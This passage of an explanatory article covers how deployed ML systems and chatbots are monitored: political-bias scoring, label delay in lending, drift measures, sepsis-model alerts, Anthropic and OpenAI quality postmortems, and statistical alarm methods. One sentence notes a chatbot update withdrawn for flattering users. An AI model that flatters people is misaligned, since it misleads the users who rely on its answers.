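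The companies also had reasons to want a good score. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), a July 2025 US executive order aimed to keep "woke" AI out of government but didn't make clear how companies could comply. Fortune (2025) described Anthropic as highlighting its neutrality while the Trump administration intensified its campaign. These incentives are a reason to distrust a definition of bias that only the developer has chosen, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

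Users, rather than the developer, could define political bias. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by its political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, which found that users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt led many models to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. But people can perceive an accurate statement as slanted. A chatbot that flattered everyone might also seem neutral, though flattery is itself a fault, as OpenAI acknowledged when it withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025.

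The company with the chatbot probably can't find a neutral definition, but it can measure how much the choice of definition matters. Anthropic has released its prompts and grading instructions, so the company could have people from different parties label the same few hundred pairs, then adjust a copy of the instructions to match each party's labels. If one version of the chatbot does better under every set of instructions, the reviewers can prefer it with some confidence. If the ranking depends on which party's labels are used, they should report that instead of a single score.

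## How performance is tracked when correct answers arrive late

People can usually judge on the same day whether a chatbot's reply breaks a policy, but learning whether an output was correct often takes much longer. A lender discovers that its credit model misjudged a borrower only when the borrower stops paying, perhaps ten months after the loan. Someone who asks a chatbot how to claim a tax refund seldom reports whether the advice worked, so most of the chatbot's answers are never labeled correct or incorrect.

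*Label delay* is the time between an output and the arrival of its label. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 15 report late or missing labels as a problem. Eight offer a workaround, usually measuring something else in place of accuracy. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, 70% of whom had met problems in deployed systems. Declining model performance was one of the common problems, and the practitioners wanted better support for tracking it, among other improvements.

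### What a lender can know today

Suppose a lender counts a loan as a default if the borrower falls 90 days behind within 12 months of approval. On Tuesday 8 December 2026, its team has complete figures for these weeks:

| Measure | Newest complete week of loans |
|---|---|
| Scores and approvals | 30 November to 6 December 2026 |
| First payment missed (due after 30 days, counted as missed 15 days later) | 12 to 18 October 2026 |
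| Default within 12 months | 1 to 7 December 2025 |

The newest accuracy figure therefore describes decisions that are a year old. If a software change damaged the model on 2 March 2026, the final labels for that week's loans would not arrive until March 2027.

Defaulted loans also get their labels sooner than repaid ones. A loan from May 2026 that has already defaulted is labelled, but one that the borrower is still repaying won't be labelled until May 2027. If the team looks only at labelled loans, every loan from May 2026 appears to have defaulted, but if it counts the rest as repaid, that month's loans look safer than they are.

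Lenders compare loans at the same age. Suppose 2.0% of the loans from May 2025 had defaulted after six months, and 5% after a year. If 2.6% of the loans from May 2026 have defaulted after six months, the team has a warning six months before the one-year default rate is known. The comparison assumes that borrowers who default do so at about the same pace as before. A payment holiday could break that assumption by postponing defaults without preventing them.

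Refused borrowers and rejected job applicants never get a label. A system can also distort the labels that do arrive. For example, a warning may lead a doctor to give antibiotics early enough to prevent serious illness, and the records could then make the correct warning look like a false alarm.

### Which changes hurt accuracy

A credit model can face four kinds of change, which differ in the harm they do and in how easily a team can see them:

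| What changes | Example | Must accuracy fall? | Visible without labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (feature drift) | More applicants are self-employed | No, it depends on how well the model handles them | Yes |
| Share of outcomes | Defaults double, but defaulters' files look the same as before | No, but the risk estimates become too low | Partly, because high scores become more common |
| Relation between inputs and outcomes (concept drift) | A large employer closes, and people with once-safe files default | Usually, unless the right decisions stay the same | No |
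| Quality of the data | A supplier puts monthly income in the field for yearly income | Only if the model relies on that field | Yes, if the values are implausible |

Feature drift can lower a model's overall accuracy even when its accuracy within each group stays the same. Suppose a model is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 80% of self-employed ones. If the self-employed share rises from 10% to 40%, overall accuracy falls from 93.5% to 89%. A fall in that share would also trigger a drift alert, even though accuracy would rise.

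When only the share of each outcome changes, the model still ranks people as well as before, but its probabilities are wrong. If the default rate doubles from 5% to 10%, an applicant whom the model puts at a 10% risk now has a risk of about 19%. The team can estimate the new default rate from the share of high scores, using the same correction as for a grader's mistakes. Suppose the model gives high scores to 70% of defaulters and 10% of repayers. If high scores rise from 13% to 16% of applicants, the implied default rate is (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 10%. This works only if new defaulters resemble earlier ones, which the team can't check without labels.

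Corrupted data can look exactly like feature drift, since average income appears to collapse in both cases. The team has to tell the two apart, because retraining a model on bad data would build the error into it. Labels can be corrupted too. If the payment system fails to record a day's payments, hundreds of reliable borrowers appear to be in arrears, and the model wrongly appears to have failed.

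### Substitutes for accuracy

Input and prediction drift are the easiest substitutes to track, because the team already has the data. A team that relies on them assumes that a system stays accurate as long as its inputs and outputs look familiar. Concept drift breaks that assumption. With millions of records, a statistical test will also find differences far too small to matter. A drift alert is therefore best treated as a reason to look for a cause.

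A second approach uses the model's own confidence. Suppose the software that sorts IT support tickets gives a probability with each choice. In March it is 95% confident about 600 of 1,000 tickets and 70% confident about the other 400, so its expected accuracy is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 85%.

In April the numbers swap, and the estimate falls to 80% before anyone has checked a ticket. The estimate is accurate only if the probabilities are as reliable on April's tickets as they were on older ones. If the company launches a product and the software confidently sends every question about it to the wrong team, the estimate won't fall. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved that any such estimate depends on assumptions about how the data have changed. Chatbots are harder to track this way, because the probability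 a chatbot assigns to a sentence depends partly on how the sentence is worded, not just on whether it is true.

Paying experts to label a random sample is the most trustworthy method where it's possible. It works for the chatbot's tax advice, which an accountant can check today, but not for predictions of who will default next year. The main obstacle is the cost of labelling enough answers. With 400 labelled answers a month and a true accuracy of 90%, the estimate has a margin of about three percentage points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87% between two months, the team would need about 1,800 labels in each. Labelling only the cases that customers escalated to staff would cost less, but those cases are likely to be unusually hard and so unrepresentative.

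Fixed test prompts separate changes in the system from changes in its users. Every few hours, a program sends the same 1,000 questions with known answers through the live service. Since the questions never change, a lower score suggests that the system has. The questions have to pass through the same servers and settings as users' requests. The test misses faults that spoil too few of its answers to noticeably lower the score, such as those that affect few requests or appear only in long conversations. Some stored answers will go out of date, and developers who tune the system to the test can raise the score without improving the service.

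*User feedback* costs little and covers situations nobody thought to test. It is a reliable measure of performance only if respondents can recognise mistakes and resemble the users who don't respond. A participant in workshops held by Rao and colleagues expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Users may also not know they can report a problem. Complaints can increase because of a news story or a designer moving the feedback button.

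Human overrides, such as tickets that staff move to another team, measure error only if staff check the software's output and judge it correctly. If the share of moved tickets falls from 8% to 4%, the software may have improved or staff may be checking less. The company can find out by deliberately misfiling 50 harmless tickets. If staff move 40 of them, they catch about 80% of errors, so the software's error rate is about 5%. If they move only 20, the error rate is about 10%, and the software may be worse than it was when staff moved 8% of tickets.

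*Task completion* covers signs such as a finished purchase or a support chat that ends without a call to an employee. These signs are misleading when people stop without getting what they needed. A customer may end a chat out of frustration, or leave satisfied with confident but wrong advice about a refund.

Naveed and colleagues list the reliability of these substitutes as an open problem. A lender can at least test its own by storing each month's drift measures and confidence estimates and comparing them with the true default figures a year later. If a measure didn't move in the months when accuracy fell, the lender should stop relying on it.

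### A sepsis model before and during the pandemic

Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software to many US hospitals, offers a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues found that daily alerts rose by 43% as the first COVID-19 wave arrived in 2020, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

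This was prediction drift. It was easy to see, but it wasn't enough to tell whether the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had postponed routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and more of them may have needed a warning.

A comparison with labels showed that the model had performed poorly before the pandemic. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked its scores for 38,455 stays at the Michigan hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The probability that the model would score a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold the researchers tested, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) and still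 raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

A drift monitor might not have flagged a problem in 2019, because it detects change, and a model can perform poorly from its first day. The hospital needed its own labels to discover the problem. Sepsis labels take days or weeks to arrive, so a hospital could check such a model against its own labels within a few months of installing it, long before a lender could check a credit model.

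### Choosing a baseline

Rao and colleagues list performance baselines as a gap in current practice, and one participant asked whether anyone had established any. The sepsis model shows one danger, that a team can mistake a period of bad performance for normal.

Training data are a natural baseline because the model learned from them, and comparing live data with them shows the total change since training. But developers often clean the training data or add extra examples of rare outcomes, so live data can differ from the baseline on the first day even though nothing has gone wrong.

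If the team compares each month only with the previous one, it will notice sudden faults but miss a slow decline. Suppose accuracy falls by half a percentage point a month and an alert requires a two-point drop from the previous month. After a year, accuracy will have fallen six points without an alert. A lasting fault also becomes part of the baseline after a month, so repairing it may trigger an alert.

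The same week last year is a better comparison for seasonal data. Loan applications in early January may differ from those in December every year because people have Christmas bills. Nine of the sources in Naveed and colleagues report trouble telling drift from seasonal variation and other noise. However, a new system has no data from last year, and a pandemic or a change of product can make the previous year a poor guide. A lender would probably do best to keep one fixed baseline from a period when labels confirmed that the model worked, and to also compare against last month to catch sudden faults and against last year to allow for seasonal changes.

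None of these choices helps if the team looks only at averages. If 5% of applicants are recent immigrants and the model's accuracy for them falls from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 points. The team should track separate figures for different groups of people. It should also track them for each software version, language and server type, because technical faults often affect only one of them.

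### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives an unusually detailed account of them. The models themselves hadn't changed. The faults were in the infrastructure that runs them:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Fix deployed from 4 September |
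| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious errors in code | Rolled back 2 September |
| Faulty word selection | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Rolled back 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. A small share of requests can affect many people because each person sends so many. If 1% of messages were misrouted at random, someone who sent 36 would have a 30% chance of being affected. The actual errors weren't random, because follow-up messages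 tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. On Amazon's cloud service the peak was 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's the share stayed below 0.0004%.

The word-selection fault was the hardest to find. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and draws one of the likelier ones. On Google's TPU chips, some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens as most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. The following August, they rewrote the code to remove the cause and took out the workaround. This exposed a separate bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on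 unrelated details, such as which operations had run before and whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic had benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and canary releases, and they didn't reveal the problem. It gives several reasons:

- Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.
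- The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random.
- When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't connect them with that day's traffic change.

By a rough calculation, the fault would have lowered a test score only slightly. If a system normally scores 80% on 1,000 fixed questions, and the fault makes a quarter of the correct answers it affects wrong, then a fault affecting 0.8% of requests lowers the score by 0.16 points, or fewer than two questions. If it affects 16% of requests, the score falls by 3.2 points, but chance alone can move such a score by up to about 2.5 points.

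Staff therefore learned of the problems mostly from user complaints, and slowly. Reports began in early August, but staff couldn't distinguish them from the normal level of complaints until late in the month. Their caution is understandable, since complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded, as Willison remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Willison also quotes an early notice in which Anthropic said the problem with Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August. On 12 September, Anthropic reported on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and had mitigations in place for each.

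Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions, and that it would run quality tests continuously on the live service. It added a pre-release check for unexpected characters and switched to an exact, though slightly less efficient, method for finding the most probable tokens. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints without exposing private conversations.

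### Later complaints about coding tools

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the staff's own use nor the main product metrics had shown a problem. The team changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. It also used a form of task completion, modelling how hour-to-hour user retention varied with details such as the software version and type of hardware. Tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse performance on some older machines. The retention data gave this finding some support, and OpenAI removed those machines.

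The team found no single large fault. One bug, which made replies switch language mid-sentence, affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Results also got worse the more often Codex summarised a long session to make room for new text. The search may have missed a fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a first-hand account by the developer johnzfitch, claims that one shipped on 1 October, before the investigation, and remained until johnzfitch reported it in January 2026.

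Anthropic had a second episode in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March, Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium, to shorten long waits. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.
- On 26 March, engineers tried to save money for users who returned to a session after more than an hour, by deleting Claude's older reasoning once. A bug deleted it again at every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. They fixed it on 10 April.
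- On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests later included one with a 3% drop, and the instruction came out on 20 April.

Anthropic says it began investigating in early March but couldn't at first reproduce the complaints, either in its evaluations or through its employees' use of the tool. Two unrelated experiments had helped to hide the deletion bug from staff. By 14 April the complaints had reached the press, in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic gave its explanation nine days later, and Fortune (2026) then reported that some users had cancelled subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses.

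Continuous tests on the live service, the main promise of 2025, would not necessarily have caught these faults. The underlying API, through which other companies' software reaches the model, was unaffected, so test questions sent there would not have revealed them. A test could find the deletion bug only by using the public version of Claude Code, leaving a session idle for an hour and then continuing it for several turns. The March change was a different kind of failure, because the tests did show a loss but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind.

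Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version and to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. It also promised a longer trial period and a gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable. These measures address the faults Anthropic found. To catch others, a team could turn each confirmed complaint into a permanent test that includes the idle time and earlier messages that led up to it.

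## How thresholds are set from the rate of false alarms

The chatbot's team raises an alert when a nightly sample of 10,000 replies contains at least 20 with dangerous medication advice, twice the usual ten. The oldest method of setting thresholds also gives 20, although the number looks arbitrary. In that method, the team works out how much the metric varies when nothing is wrong, then sets the threshold at a level that chance alone will seldom reach.

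### Control charts

Shewhart sketched the first modern *control chart* in a May 1924 memorandum. The chart plots a metric over time, with a line at the baseline average and a limit on either side. By custom, the limits are three standard deviations from the average, where a standard deviation is the typical size of the chance variation. If nothing has changed and the values follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 0.27% of points, or one in 370, fall outside the limits and raise a false alarm. NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook for engineers, calls this sort of figure arbitrary. The right rate depends on how often managers will accept searching for a cause that doesn't exist.

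For a share, such as the prevalence of harmful replies, the limit depends on the sample size. If the usual rate is *p* and the grader judges *n* replies a day, the upper limit is

*p* + 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Suppose 0.5% of the chatbot's replies break the policy, counting all kinds of harm together. With 10,000 graded replies a day, the standard deviation is 0.07 percentage points and the upper limit is about 0.71%. With 500 replies, the limit is about 1.45%. If the true rate doubled to 1%, the larger sample would almost certainly raise an alert on the first night, but the smaller one would do so on only about one night in eight. The smaller sample also has no usable lower limit, because the formula gives a number below zero. A sudden drop in harmful replies therefore can't trigger an alert, even though it may mean that the grader has stopped working.

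The one-in-370 figure is only approximate for rare events. For medication advice, the average count is 10 and the standard deviation is about 3.2, so the upper limit is 19.5 and the team sets its threshold at 20. If the counts followed a normal distribution, they would exceed the upper limit by chance about one night in 740. They actually do so one night in 290, because counts of rare events have a longer tail on the high side. NIST gives a more extreme case, in which a sample contains 0.8 events on average and the chance of exceeding the upper limit is 0.9%, compared with about 0.1% under a normal distribution. For rare harms, a team should calculate the threshold from the exact distribution of counts, which any statistics package can do.

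The formula also treats chance as the only source of variation, but users ask about different things on different days. This matters most in large samples. If the company graded all million replies, the upper limit would be 0.52%, and the rate could exceed it during a busy exam week. The team can instead estimate the standard deviation from the nightly figures, by averaging the absolute differences between successive nights and dividing by 1.128. If the rate typically moves by 0.12 points from one night to the next, the standard deviation is about 0.11 points and the limit rises to 0.82%.

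Engineers call a process "in control" when its points stay within the limits, which means only that the process is predictable. Like a drift monitor, a control chart can't show that the usual level is too high. A system that gives a million replies a day, with a steady 0.5% of them bad, can be in control while producing 5,000 bad replies a day.

### Small shifts that last

If the rate rises from 0.5% to 0.57%, or one standard deviation, and stays there, users get about 700 more bad replies a day. A chart with limits at three standard deviations takes 44 nights on average to raise an alert. Tightening the limits to two standard deviations cuts the delay to about six nights, but raises the frequency of false alarms from one night in 370 to one in 22.

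A bigger sample lets the chart detect a rise sooner without giving more false alarms. With 40,000 graded replies a night, the standard deviation halves, so the same rise equals two standard deviations. The chart detects it in about six nights and still gives a false alarm only one night in 370. But the company has to pay for four times as much grading.

An easier improvement is to judge several nights together, since six slightly high nights in a row are stronger evidence than one. Factories have long added rules for such patterns, such as an alert after eight consecutive points on the same side of the average. According to NIST, the usual set of extra rules raises false alarms from one in 371 points to about one in 92.

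The *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence more efficiently. Each night, the team takes the count of bad replies, subtracts the average and a small allowance *k*, and adds the result to a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + count − average − *k*).

An alert goes out when the total exceeds a limit *h*. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good nights doesn't build up credit against a later problem. For the chatbot, the average is 50 bad replies in 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 7. With *k* at half a standard deviation (3.5) and *h* at four (28), a run of bad nights might look like this:

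| Night | Bad replies | Excess over 53.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 55 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 61 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 57 | 3.5 | 17.0 |
| 5 | 60 | 6.5 | 23.5 |
| 6 | 59 | 5.5 | 29.0 |

The CUSUM raises an alert on the sixth night, although no night came near the control chart's limit of 71.

NIST compares the average number of points before an alert for a CUSUM with these settings and for an ordinary chart:

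| Size of the lasting shift | CUSUM | Ordinary chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 336 | 371 |
| Half a standard deviation | 27 | 155 |
| One | 8.4 | 44 |
| Two | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Three | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The comparison somewhat favors the CUSUM, because its column covers only increases, while the ordinary chart also detects decreases. An ordinary chart that detected only increases, with a false alarm every 336 points, would find a shift of one standard deviation in about 25 points, which is still three times as long as the CUSUM takes. For large, sudden faults, the ordinary chart is as good or slightly better, so many teams could reasonably run both.

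To set up a CUSUM, the team must choose the size of shift it most wants to catch. University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of course slides, gives the rule that *k* should be half that shift. The CUSUM then has the shortest average delay of any chart with the same interval between false alarms. With a smaller *k*, the chart detects small shifts sooner but reacts slowly to large ones.

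An *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) does a similar job. Each night, it blends the new figure with the previous average, giving the new figure a weight of 0.2 to 0.3. With a weight of 0.3, averaging reduces the standard deviation to 42% of the nightly one, which lowers the chatbot's upper limit from 0.71% to 0.59%. The EWMA may be easier to explain to managers than a CUSUM because it's a smoothed version of the percentage they already see.

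### The population stability index

These charts each follow a single number, but a lender may want to know whether its whole mix of applicants has changed. Banks usually measure this with the *population stability index* (PSI). The analyst sorts applicants into bins, such as bands of credit score, and compares each bin's share of current applicants with its share of the baseline:

PSI = sum over bins of (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share / baseline share).

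Identical distributions give zero. An invented lender with three risk bands might get these figures:

| Risk band | Baseline | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the name and customary cut-offs of the population stability index (PSI) to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 required no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 called for investigation, and a higher value could mean rebuilding the model. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, uses 0.2 as the upper cut-off instead, as does Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a help page for statistical software.

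None of these cut-offs is based on a calculation of harm. If 2% of low-risk, 5% of medium-risk and 15% of high-risk borrowers default, the change in the table raises the lender's expected default rate from 5.5% to 6.8%, an increase of nearly a quarter. The PSI for this change is 0.063, so a lender following Lewis's rule would do nothing.

The cut-offs also ignore sample size. Even when nothing has changed, two samples never match exactly, so PSI is always somewhat above zero. With *n* cases in the baseline and *m* in the current sample, its average without drift is about

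(bins − 1) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*).

The full distribution is a chi-square curve with (bins − 1) degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/*n* + 1/*m*). An analyst can therefore look up the value that PSI will exceed only 5% of the time when nothing has changed. For ten bins and a baseline of 10,000 applicants:

| Current applicants | Average PSI without drift | Value that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
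| 50 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Even without drift, a branch with 50 applicants a week will usually be told to investigate. A national lender with 10,000 could take no action on a PSI of 0.05, even though that is about 15 times the value that chance alone rarely exceeds. At least for data without drift, PSI tends to decrease as sample size grows, not increase as Minitab's help page warns.

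Potgieter and colleagues tested the 0.25 cut-off on a million simulated datasets for each case. With ten equal bins, 50 applicants and no shift, PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of datasets. They then simulated a moderate shift, with a true PSI of 0.1. PSI reached the cut-off, which means a rebuild under Lewis's rule, in 54.6% of datasets with 50 applicants but only 0.03% with 500. Potgieter and colleagues count the result with 500 applicants as a failure to detect the shift. That's a little harsh, since a value of 0.1 only leads to an investigation under the rule, and a larger sample should make a mistaken rebuild less likely. The results with 50 applicants are much stronger evidence against the rule.

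A lender could replace the fixed cut-off with the 5% value for its own sample sizes. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk Model Monitoring*, tested this approach in simulations and found that false alarms stayed close to 5%. When they shifted the average of a normal distribution by a quarter of a standard deviation, the test detected the change 32% of the time with 200 cases in each sample and 96% of the time with 1,000. They recommend at least 400 cases in each sample and at least five expected cases in every bin. They appear to misstate the sample size in one of their checks, because the average PSI of 0.018 fits samples of 1,000, not the 500 they report, but the formula is well established.

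The minimum for each bin matters because one sparse bin can dominate the total, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns. Suppose 0.1% of baseline applicants were born in Portugal, and two of this week's 50 were. That bin's share has risen from 0.1% to 4%, which alone adds 0.14 to the PSI. The analyst should merge sparse bins before calculating the PSI.

A statistical threshold has the opposite weakness in large samples, where it flags changes too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) therefore suggests measuring the size of the change, for example by the overlap between the two distributions. In the table of risk bands, the overlap is 40% + 30% + 20% = 90%, so a tenth of the applicants have moved between bands.

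Potgieter and colleagues propose a test that allows for a tolerable change. The lender first decides how far any bin's share may move, say five percentage points, and the test raises an alert only if the data show a larger move. The alert threshold adjusts to the sample size and the number of bins. The tolerance also has a financial meaning, because with the default rates above, moves of up to five points in each band can change the overall default rate by at most 1.1 points. The lender still has to choose the tolerance, but managers can discuss a five-point move more sensibly than a PSI of 0.25.

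### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (KS) compares two distributions without sorting their values into bins. For every possible value, it compares the shares of baseline and current cases at or below that value, then finds the largest gap between them. If 40% of baseline applicants were 30 or younger and 52% of current ones are, the largest gap is at least 0.12. Without drift, the largest gap exceeds 1.36 × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*) about 5% of the time. For *n* = 10,000 baseline applicants and *m* = 200 current ones, that threshold is 0.097, so this change in age would raise an alert.

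The test suits continuous quantities such as age and income. For data that fall into a few categories, the standard threshold does not give a 5% false alarm rate, because the correct threshold depends on the size of each category.

### Many tests every day

The lender's model might use 14 features, such as income, age and loan size. If a program tests each of them every day at the 5% level, and the features are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

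1 − 0.95^14 = 51%.

The team would get false alarms on about 15 days a month. In practice, features are often correlated, so the false alarms fall on fewer days, but they still average 0.7 a day. The chatbot's team will have the same problem once it counts each language separately. With 20 languages and five kinds of harm, it would have 100 charts, and even limits at three standard deviations would produce at least one false alarm on about a quarter of nights.

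The *Bonferroni correction* divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. With an accepted rate of 5%, each of the 14 features is tested at a level of 0.05/14, or about 0.36%. The chance of any false alarm in a day is then at most 5%, whether or not the features are related.

This correction makes real changes harder to detect. If one feature changes by three times its standard error, a test at the 5% level detects the change on about 85% of days, and a test at 0.36% detects it on about 53%. To get back to 85%, the lender would need about 1.7 times as many applicants per day. The correction also limits false alarms only within a single day. To have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in a whole month, the lender would have to divide the 5% level by 14 × 30, and would then detect the change on about 20% of days.

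The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which Bommasani and colleagues used on the pymetrics positions, limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of flagged features that are false alarms. The program sorts the 14 results from smallest to largest *p*-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed when nothing has changed. It compares the first *p*-value with 1/14 of 5%, the second with 2/14 of 5%, and so on. It then finds the last *p*-value at or below its limit and flags that result and all those before it. If the four smallest *p*-values are 0.001, 0.006, 0.010 and 0.013, and the others are large, Bonferroni flags only the first feature, while Benjamini-Hochberg flags all four.

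That makes it the better choice when one fault, such as a broken data feed, disturbs many features at once. When a fault affects only one feature, it is hardly more sensitive than Bonferroni. A team can also run fewer tests. If the model barely uses an applicant's postcode, for example, the team can skip that test, because an alert about postcodes will seldom lead to action.

### Singh's experiment

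Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often common drift detectors raise false alarms when they run every day. The test used about 30,000 records with 14 features from Adult Income, a standard census dataset. On each of 30 simulated days, a program drew a random batch from the same records that served as the baseline, so every alarm was false. Singh repeated this five times for each batch size from 50 to 500.

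The five detectors were PSI with ten bins and a cut-off of 0.2, the KS test, two methods that compare all features together (maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, and least-squares density difference, or LSDD), and *adversarial validation*, which trains a classifier to tell new records from old ones and raises an alarm if the classifier separates them too well. In a second experiment, Singh gradually raised the ages in the data by up to 20 years and measured the share of days on which each detector detected the change.

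| Detector | False alarm days, batch of 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 20-year shift noticed, batch of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 84% of days |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 46% |

PSI raised an alarm every day with batches of 50 and almost never with batches of 250 or more. The formula also predicts fewer alarms with larger batches, but Singh's counts are higher. With batches of 100, the formula implies alarms on about seven days out of 30, assuming ten well-filled bins and 14 independent features, while Singh found alarms on 29. Sparse bins are a likely reason. Some values are very rare in the census data because most people in it were born in the United States and had no capital gains.

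Other results in the paper are inconsistent. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, and a chart in the paper supports this, but the detailed tables give identical false alarms with and without it for every detector and batch size. The paper puts the corrected significance level at about 0.007, although 0.05/14 is 0.0036. It also reports that the correction reduced sensitivity, but gives no detection rates for the corrected tests to support this.

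Singh also reports fewer false alarms from the KS tests than the described method should produce. Fourteen uncorrected tests a day should give false alarms on about 15 days out of 30 if the features are independent, and a single daily test should give them on 1.5 days. Singh reports only 0.2 to 0.4 per 30 days. The program may have applied a stricter rule than the paper describes.

The ranking of the detectors is therefore weak evidence. The PSI result is more believable because theory and the simulations by Potgieter and colleagues support it, but it is mainly about the fixed cut-off of 0.2. Singh gave three of the other detectors thresholds that adjust to the batch size, and PSI would probably have done much better with one.

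### Tests that stay valid however often a team looks

Corrections for multiple tests require a team to know how many tests it will run. An engineer watching a canary release doesn't know this, because he or she will keep refreshing the figures and stop the release as soon as they look bad. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. If the engineer applies a 5% test to the growing data 20 times at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%.

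*Anytime-valid* tests allow for this. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines the guarantee in terms of a level α, such as 5%. If nothing is wrong, the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most α, however long it runs. Ordinary control charts can't offer this guarantee, because a chart that gives a false alarm one night in 370 is certain to give one eventually.

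The imaginary gambler who bet that the hiring software was unfair was one such test. In a fair game, the gambler's money is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected value after the next bet is whatever it is now. A gambler who starts with $1 can't expect to gain, so the money is unlikely to become large. By *Ville's inequality*, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α.

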